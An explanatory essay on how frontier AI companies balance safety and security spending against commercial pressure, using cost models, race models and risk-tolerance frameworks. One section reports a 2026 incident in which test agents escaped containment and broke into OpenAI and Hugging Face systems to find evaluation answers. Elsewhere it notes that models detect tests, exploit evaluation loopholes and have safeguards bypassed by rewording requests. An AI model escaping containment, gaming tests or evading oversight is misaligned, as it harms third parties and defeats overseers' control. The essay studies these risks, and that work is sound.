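# How frontier AI companies weigh safety and security spending against commercial pressure

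## What frontier developers protect against, and what they build to do it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in the world. The best known are Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. They sell access to their models and raise money on the promise of better ones. The abilities that customers pay for can also do harm. For example, a model that can help a bank find flaws in its software can also help a thief find them. Frontier developers therefore test their models for dangerous abilities and build protections against them. Each protection takes money, people or time that the company could have put into its next product.

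How dangerous a model is depends partly on those protections. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a model's usefulness to an attacker depends on the safeguards its developer installs and how the developer tests them. He also argues that the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei's company builds such models, so he has an obvious interest in the idea that careful building makes them safe. But it is hard to dispute the narrower claim that the same model can be released with strong or weak protections, and that someone has to choose between them.

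### From pretraining to general release

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text and other data, and picks up general knowledge from it. That stage alone can take months and use tens of thousands of specialised chips, Amodei said in a 2024 interview that The Decoder summarised in *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. In late 2026, Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story that WSOC-TV ran.

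Developers can also leave material about weapons out of the training data, but this has limits. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, notes that the biology a model needs for vaccine work overlaps with the biology of modifying a pathogen. A model can also gain a dangerous ability by combining pieces of information that each seemed harmless enough to pass the filter.

A freshly pretrained model has broad abilities but no particular habit of refusing anything. Developers shape its behaviour in post-training. They show it examples of good answers, including refusals. They also ask people which of two answers is better and reward the model for the preferred kind, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Increasingly, they have another AI system grade the answers against written principles. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to carry out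 long practical tasks, such as writing software, by trial and error. The result is an agent, a system that runs programs and uses tools without a person directing each step. A company can stop at this stage too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models in the summer of 2026 and that its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

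Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations during training and test more intensively before release. Testers might ask a model to find and exploit flaws in real software, or compare how far novices get on a biology task with and without the model's help. They often switch off some safeguards to measure the most the model can do. The results can raise or lower a company's estimate of risk. In its published assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, Anthropic found that the model had the strongest cyber abilities of any it had released. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain.

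A clean result on a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe than it used to be. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Some outside testers also told Axios that companies now give them days with a new model, where they once had weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

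A developer's own staff usually use a model before customers do, often for research on its successor. This internal deployment long drew less attention than release. A company can hold back at this stage by limiting who uses the model and for what. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During that time it will not use the model for research into making later models more capable, though security and safety research can go ahead once the company judges internal use safe, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026).

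At general release, the final stage, a company has more options than releasing a model or withholding it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology; organisations working in those fields must apply for Mythos. As long as the weights stay on its own servers or those of its cloud partners, the developer can add filters later or cut off an abusive customer. Some developers instead publish the weights, known as an open-weight release. Anyone can then run and alter the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

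### Misuse, theft and models that act on their own

The best-documented danger is misuse, in which people use a model to attack computer systems or to make biological, chemical or other weapons. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, though it had not shown that they would. The evidence for cyberattacks is more direct, since the companies' own security analyses have found criminals and state-associated groups using AI tools in real operations.

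Testing a model's abilities shows how bad a theft would be, but not whether someone will steal it. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or account checks, so the developer loses control of every dangerous ability the model has. Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month to pretraining to harden the weights against theft, in a passage quoted by the critical newsletter Tech Trenches in *Same Song, New Ticker*. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights, by training its own model on the first model's answers. Developers call this distillation, and Anthropic strengthened its defences against it in Fable 5.2, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

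The remaining danger is that a model does harm nobody asked for. Until the summer of 2026, a sceptic could dismiss this as a problem seen mostly in laboratory experiments.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment with no direct internet access and fewer safeguards than its public products. The models escaped and broke into part of OpenAI's research systems, then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for the test's answers. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) cites a count by the AI research institute METR of roughly 700 agents attacking Hugging Face over six days. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no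 evidence of tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

The damage was small, but the timing unsettled people. The model behind most of the activity was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026), so every protection tied to release came too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face if it had been running on the tests. By then the company had monitors on many of its training runs, but not on these tests. OpenAI says it left safeguards off to measure maximum ability. That is a better reason to leave off filters that block a model's actions than to leave off monitors,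 which can watch a test without lowering the score.

METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reported, so one company's carelessness probably doesn't fully explain the July incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. He gave two reasons for slowing the whole field down: the July incident and AI's growing part in building its own successors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had long favoured speed, said afterwards that developers may have to pace their work so that society can adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

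### Safeguards and security

Companies address these dangers with two kinds of work, usually done by different teams. Safeguards limit what a deployed model will do, either for everyone or for particular users. Security protects the model's weights, research secrets and the company's systems from theft or intrusion.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards into five kinds:

- Limits on what the model knows, through filtered training data or attempts to make it "unlearn" a subject.
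- Training that makes it refuse harmful requests and keep to its task when it works alone.
- Detection, in which automated classifiers read requests and answers and step in when they find something dangerous.
- Access rules, such as identity checks and restricted versions.
- Help for outside defenders, mainly shared information and tools.

None of the methods that act on the model itself is strong alone. Retraining a model on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo its training to refuse, and people can often get past a refusal by rewording the request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. "Unlearned" knowledge tends to come back with modest effort. Developers therefore combine several safeguards and hope that an attacker who gets past one will be stopped by another. These safeguards also depend on keeping the weights secure, because someone who steals them can run the model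 without classifiers or identity checks and retrain it to stop refusing.

Security work looks more like ordinary corporate defence, on a larger scale. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to the Argentine newspaper La Nación in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Since July 2026, the same teams have had to contain models as well as keep intruders out. OpenAI responded to the incident largely by isolating its test environments further, reducing research systems' internet access and tightening control over who can reach the weights.

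Safeguards are the protection customers notice most, because a filter that blocks attackers also blocks some defenders. When Hugging Face's investigators took the attack records to commercial frontier models during the break-in, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands. The investigators finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model on their own machines, according to SecurityBrief UK. Developers know that they lose goodwill over such refusals. Anthropic advertised Fable 5.2 partly on the claim that it had about 55% fewer unnecessary safety blocks than the previous version.

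Security measures affect researchers most. OpenAI introduced its first emergency controls in July "at the cost of research velocity", and Anthropic now requires its most sensitive models to run on computing clusters that few employees can access. Each rule like these adds another access request or delays an experiment.

Skilled staff are scarce, and the people who can make a model safer are often the ones who could make it more capable. Mynavi News reported that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees into safety and related work during 2026, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. Companies face the same choice with computing power, because chips used to monitor models cannot train them or serve customers at the same time. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in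 reinforcement learning or evaluations, and said it was putting significantly more computing power into this.

Some safety testing requires cash purchases. A testing company that wanted to build a harder cybersecurity evaluation found that it would have to buy unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. These sums are small for a frontier developer, but not for the outside firms that do much of the testing.

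Time may be the most valuable thing a developer gives up for safety. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Outsiders have to take the six-week figure partly on trust because, as Tech Trenches objected, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company alone decides when the work is good enough to resume.

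### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer names capability thresholds and states which protections it will have in place when a model crosses one. It is an attempt to make these decisions in advance, because a company that waits for a dangerous test result will have to decide under pressure, with a launch date approaching.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI will not deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must have appropriate security in place while still developing the model. Under this framework and most others, the developer tests whether a model has crossed the threshold, then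 applies the protections and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. How strict the requirement is depends heavily on how the developer interprets "sufficiently", and developers define acceptable risk in quite different ways.

The nonprofit METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September, calling it a Responsible Scaling Policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and four more joined them later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of these policies began as voluntary commitments, but California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

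A framework saves a company money by letting it put off the most expensive protections until a model is capable enough to need them. This works only if tests detect the threshold in time and the rules apply at the stage where harm can happen. When METR compared the twelve policies, all of them covered safeguards at deployment and eleven covered the security of weights, but only eight set conditions for halting development. OpenAI's policy was one of the eight, and seven months after the comparison its research prototype broke into Hugging Face.

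## Why a developer may spend less on protection than the risk warrants

A developer pays the whole cost of its protections, but much of the harm they prevent would fall on other people. If someone used a stolen model to attack a chain of hospitals, the developer would lose customers and face lawsuits, but the hospitals and their patients would probably lose far more. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Externalities can lead even a careful company to spend too little on protection, and competition can make the shortfall larger.

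### How much protection pays for itself

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should pay to protect a set of information. In slightly simplified notation, the firm chooses the spending z that makes this total as small as possible:

z + p(z)L

Here p(z) is the chance of a breach once the firm has spent z, and L is the loss the firm itself would bear. Their product is the expected loss. The firm should keep spending as long as one more dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar.

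The model assumes that p(z) equals the firm's original risk, v, when it spends nothing, that each further dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that enough spending can bring the risk as close to zero as the firm likes, but never to zero. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves that meet these assumptions, v/(1 + αz)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β describe how well the spending works. They proved that for both families, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) adds that a firm can do better by spending more on a moderately vulnerable system than on a highly vulnerable one, if the money does more good there.

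The 37% is an upper limit, so the best amount to spend may be lower, and the limit does not hold for every curve. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2006) constructed a curve that meets all of the original assumptions but for which the best level of spending is almost 50% of the expected loss. Dropping one assumption, that the curve's second derivative is continuous, raised the figure to close to 100%. In these examples, a firm can remove the threat completely for a finite sum, which makes the last part of that spending worthwhile. Willemson also saw no reason to think that either of the original families of curves describes a real threat.

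An example with invented numbers, in millions of dollars, shows what the externality does. Let p(z) = 0.1/(1 + 0.01z), which belongs to the first family. With no spending the risk is 10%. The first 100 halves it, and halving it again takes another 200. Now suppose a theft of model weights would cost the developer 10,000, or $10 billion. One more million pays for itself until

0.001 × 10,000 / (1 + 0.01z)² = 1

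which gives z of about 216 and leaves a risk of 3.2%. That is about 22% of the initial expected loss of 1,000, well under the ceiling. If the theft would cost everyone together 1,000,000, or $1 trillion, the same calculation gives about 3,060 and leaves a risk of 0.3%.

The developer in this example has made no mistake, because raising its spending from 216 to 3,060 would cost it about 2,850 and reduce its own expected losses by about 285. The same increase would save society about 28,500.

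Companies can take harm to others into account. In the example, a developer that counted a tenth of that harm would spend about 944 and leave a risk of just under 1%, so good intentions could matter a great deal. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. This legal form requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose, but does not set how much weight each should get.

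A company's own loss is also limited, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Insurance premiums could make a company bear more of the cost of a disaster in advance, but *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, made a the same point about limited losses when he said that Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Investors therefore have little financial reason to pay extra to avoid the worst outcomes, although the people who run these companies have a personal reason to avoid them, because they would die too.

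This analysis borrows a model of ordinary data breaches that fits frontier AI only loosely. Nobody can estimate p(z) or L for a frontier model with any confidence. The model also assumes that early spending reduces risk the most, which may be wrong. Kjell Hausken, whom Willemson cites, showed that the 37% ceiling can fail if risk falls slowly at first and then more steeply as spending rises. Defending model weights against a determined state might follow this pattern, with partial measures reducing the risk very little. A company in that position might reasonably spend either a very large amount or almost nothing.

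### The price of arriving late

Gordon and Loeb's firm loses nothing by waiting. A frontier developer often does, because testing and fixing a model can keep it off the market. Suppose each million spent on protection also costs the developer d million in delayed sales. It now minimises

(1 + d)z + p(z)L

If d is 3 and the developer's own loss is still 10,000 million, the best level of spending falls from 216 million to about 58 million, and the remaining risk doubles to 6.3%. Once d reaches 9, the developer's best choice is to spend nothing and accept the full 10% risk, because the first million of protection cuts the expected loss by only about 10 million.

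Society loses something from the delay because people wait longer for a useful product, but it loses less than the developer does. If customers buy from a rival in the meantime, the rival gains most of what the developer gives up. Delay therefore widens the gap between what a company wants to spend on protection and what would be best for everyone. The formula probably overstates the problem for protections that staff can put in place while training continues, such as tighter access controls. It fits best when a bad test result sends a finished model back for more training.

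In this industry d is probably high, because models go out of date quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The same report cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months. A six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead. A late model may also have to sell for less, since the price of AI text processing has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar data.

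### More rivals, less caution

So far the developer has treated its competitors' behaviour as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when each competitor reacts to the others.

In their model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

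Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest version, no team knows anybody's capability, not even its own. Every team then chooses

s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and it is 80%.

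A team has less to lose by reducing safety when it has more rivals. A small reduction raises its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the team bears the extra risk only if it wins, which happens one time in five when there are five teams, compared with one time in two when there are two.

Enmity (e) matters just as much. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, and with five teams the chance of disaster drops from 80% to 60%. A team may have a high e because it sincerely believes its rivals are dangerous, rather than because it is greedy. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the model, this concern pushes a team towards more risk, even though it may be a good reason to stay ahead.

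In the model, disaster is more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader's level of safety then equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so a team with a narrow lead takes few precautions. With two teams and μ and e both at 1, making capabilities public raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. Frontier developers publish test scores for each new AI model and are often only months apart, so this version is probably closest to their situation.

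More teams bring more danger except when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win as the number of teams grows. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

These percentages are unsuitable as forecasts because the model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers sell a series of AI models and take turns in the lead. Yeni Şafak notes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. A company that expects to be selling something next year has more reason to protect its reputation than a team in a single race. The model also counts only the winner's safety, but a company can do damage without winning, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. In this respect, the model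 underestimates the risk of having many developers.

It also assumes that safety always costs speed, and that a team gains nothing from being seen as careful.

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that a careful company can lead its competitors to be more careful too. He calls this a "Race to the Top", which he distinguishes from a race to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. The careful company publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them, and describes risks in detail so that the public can better oversee the industry. It also competes for staff on its record. When a candidate picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He says customers and the media sometimes have a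 similar effect.

The idea makes economic sense, because an accident costs a company more if staff and customers would leave it for being careless. In the earlier example, increasing the developer's own loss from 10,000 to 40,000 raises its best level of spending from 216 to about 532 and halves the remaining risk from 3.2% to 1.6%. Published methods instead make protection cheaper. If each dollar bought twice as much protection, the developer would spend only about 174, and the risk would still fall from 3.2% to 2.2%.

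It is harder to say how well this works in practice. Safety frameworks are the best example of imitation, since Anthropic adopted the first and other developers then wrote their own. But governments were also pressing for them, so it is unclear from this history how many companies would have followed Anthropic without that pressure. The evidence about recruits is Amodei's own recollection. It is plausible, because these companies compete fiercely for a small number of people, but he also has an interest in promoting his company.

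Customers seem to push developers both toward and away from stronger safeguards. By September 2026 Anthropic was trying to relax some of the safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models because customers had complained about how often the models refused, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Fewer refusals need not mean less safety if the filters get better at telling attackers from defenders. Anthropic also introduced a way to monitor business customers' use for safety without storing their data, after at first requiring storage. Axios described the approach as very similar to one that OpenAI had recently previewed. Anthropic seems to have copied a useful safeguard, though the benefit to customers was more privacy.

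Yeni Şafak reported that open-weight models handled more than half of text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Many customers will evidently pay more for a better model, but we can't tell from these figures whether they would pay more for a safer one.

The race to the top probably works best for practices that are visible and fairly cheap to copy, and it has done less for expensive ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". He also admits to a tension in his strategy, because a company has the most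 influence on others when it leads, but leading speeds everyone up. He now wants legislation to control the pace, which suggests that he does not expect good examples to be enough.

### What companies are known to spend

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a specialist in AI alignment, led the team.

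Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had come second to new products. Sam Altman agreed that the company had more to do. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike joined Anthropic the same month. Amodei's theory relies on moves like this, but by then OpenAI had lost the people who were asking for more computing power.

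Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, safety's share of its computing power could have shrunk, because the 20% applied only to what the company had secured by mid-2023. If the total had since grown tenfold, the same amount would have made up 2% of it.

Public figures for 2025 and 2026 are scarce, and those below are not budgets. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The 100 or more people it was moving into safety and related work that autumn would be about 2% of its staff, not counting those who already worked on safety. OpenAI's statement about giving monitoring more computing power did not include an amount. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying AI's effects on the economy and society with governments, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports, but this money is not for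 protections.

None of these numbers is a company's total spending on safeguards or on security, and they can't be used to rank developers. Overall spending does not help much either. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, but that capacity could have been used to train a new model, answer customers or watch for misuse.

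Even a proper budget would need careful reading, because some staff do both safety and product work, and a filter that stops attackers may also be the reason a bank signs a contract. Better methods can also reduce both spending and risk, so a company that spends less than its rival may not be more reckless.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus helps show how cautious a frontier developer can afford to be. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but about $72 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because its convertible notes and similar instruments rose in value along with the company.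 *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) puts the operating loss at just over $700 million, less than the $1.1 billion the company earned in interest.

The company also had enough cash to pay for more guards, testers or software audits. It held about $112 billion at the end of June, plus another $19 billion in short-term investments.

Selling less would be much harder. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, by Yeni Şafak's count. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* gives $475 billion, and Mowshowitz gives roughly $800 billion. The totals apparently differ because they cover different contracts. Anthropic cannot cancel most of the agreements in the $475 billion figure. According to Hindustan Times, the contracts with one supplier, SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all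 the capacity is running, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

Anthropic's income is much less certain than its bills. Kedrosky found that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage, and they can cut back at any time. Anthropic told investors that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A long delay to a new model could cause such a slowdown. The large computing contracts Anthropic signed to grow have therefore made caution more expensive.

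Anthropic warns that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that do not adopt similar limits, as Yeni Şafak reports. It also warns that a dangerous ability might come to light only after release, and that it might then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", according to The New Republic. The company says its models might also develop too quickly for it to put adequate protections in place. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and new rules for all of them. That gives each company a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but it also lets each one benefit from protections that the others pay for.

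Companies put risk factors in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so a warning does not show how likely a loss is or how large it would be. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). These sections also describe harm to the business, which in the earlier example is the 10,000 that the company would lose. The other 990,000 matters to shareholders only if some of it reaches the company through lawsuits, lost customers or regulation.

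Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, the core of the business plan is to have AI systems build their own successors, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but within about a month it did, by putting off its next pretraining run.

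## How developers define the risk they will accept

Some risk always remains after a developer finds a dangerous ability and adds protections, so the developer must still decide whether to go ahead. Risk managers call this remaining risk the residual risk and compare it with the tolerable risk, the most that a decision-maker will accept in return for the benefits. In the invented example of a model theft, the option that cost society the least still left a 0.3% chance of disaster, which a regulator might think far too high.

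Companies can define acceptable risk by what a model can do, by how likely it is to cause a given amount of harm, by how much further they could reasonably reduce the risk, or by weighing the risk against the benefits. Their published frameworks mix these methods and rely most on what the model can do.

### Capability thresholds

Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 set capability thresholds. These thresholds are practical because a developer can test a model for an ability before anyone has used it to do harm, and an outside tester with access to the model can repeat the test.

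OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. A Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". At that level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The company first rated a model Critical in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with the right tools and access the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

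A capability threshold sets when a developer needs protections, but not how well they must work. It also leaves a company some room to avoid crossing it. Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" are open to interpretation, and a weak test can miss an ability. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy changes that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, though it doubted that it had badly underestimated the models. A company can also rewrite the threshold, as Anthropic did in May 2026 for new biological and chemical weapons, to "better track the threat model of concern".

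Some thresholds are hard to test. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its normal pace and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if more computing power and better algorithms would normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, double the pace would mean an 81-fold gain. To apply the second condition, the company has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help, which no test of a model can measure.

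In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like". METR later reviewed the company's reasoning, with access to a great deal of non-public data, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

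Five days after that review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company had said the day before that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the expected pace of research. Anthropic said it had met the threshold before any released model had clearly done so, which shows that companies do not always use this flexibility to delay. But saying so committed Anthropic to less than it might once have, because many of the measures its current policy attaches to the threshold are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

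### Probability and severity

Older industries often limit how likely an accident of a given severity may be. Aviation regulators, for example, want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to have no more than about a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight hour. A limit like this applies to the danger itself, whatever technology causes it.

To use a numerical risk limit, a frontier developer would have to estimate how many people want to cause a disaster, how many of them would get past its safeguards and how often they would then succeed. Nobody has records for AI-assisted pandemics like the long failure records engineers have for pumps and valves, and attackers adapt to whatever defence they meet. Outsiders can examine the inputs, but they cannot check the result against experience. A company can make its risk look acceptable by choosing optimistic inputs or by choosing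 what the limit covers. If the limit applies to each model separately, for instance, a company could release ten models and take ten times the risk.

In practice, companies define how severe a harm must be, but not how probable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that none of the twelve frameworks combined the two into a limit. Definitions of severity differ widely. California's Senate Bill 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. xAI, which makes the Grok models, uses more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's "severe harm" begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An attack that killed 500 people would be well above xAI's threshold but below OpenAI's. Anthropic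 reserves "catastrophic risk" for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

### A worked example

Suppose a developer states that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone will use its models in an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is

0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 a year

The developer's stated risk is high by the standards of nuclear power, though one death a year might seem tolerable for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has a target that the total probability of accidents killing 100 or more people at a nuclear site should be no more than about 1 in 100,000 a year. The developer's risk is ten times that level, and the attack would kill a hundred times as many people as the smallest accident the target covers.

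The stated probability depends on other estimates. Say that a capable group makes a serious attempt once every ten years, that it has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, and that an attack then succeeds one time in ten. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.01 by 0.1 gives the 1 in 10,000. If only the chance of getting past the safeguards changes, the result moves like this:

| Chance of getting past the safeguards | Yearly probability of the attack | Expected deaths a year | Compared with the nuclear level |
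|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | Equal |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 10 times |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100 times |

This input could easily be wrong by more than that. A determined group would keep trying, so a filter that stops 99% of attempts doesn't correspond to the 1% row. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a group that makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The expected deaths then rise to about 63 a year, and the risk to more than 600 times the nuclear level. The developer could reduce this risk by banning accounts after a few suspicious requests, so a useful estimate would have to cover the whole system of safeguards, including how quickly it reacts.

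The nuclear figure applies to one site, so if five developers each met it exactly, the public would face roughly five times that risk. Regulators also set it for a technology whose benefits are fairly well known, so the right figure for AI might be higher or lower.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law also requires operators to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator must keep adding protections until the money, time or trouble needed for the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This standard is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In the theft example, society did best with about $3.1 billion of spending. If "grossly" means three times, the developer would have to spend about $5.4 billion, and the remaining risk would fall from 0.3% to about 0.2%.

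To apply the rule, a company needs to know the cost and effect of each further measure, but it does not need a reliable estimate of the total risk. An inspector can ask why the company has not adopted a filter or access control that a rival already uses, and the company must then justify the omission.

A company can weaken the rule by exaggerating the burden of a safety measure. With frontier AI, the largest burden is often delay. If a developer may count a lost lead over its competitors as part of that burden, stronger competition would lower the level of protection that counts as "reasonable". The rule also sets no upper limit on risk. When no good protection exists, a company might do everything practicable and still run a very large risk. The British nuclear regulator deals with this by combining the rule with numerical targets.

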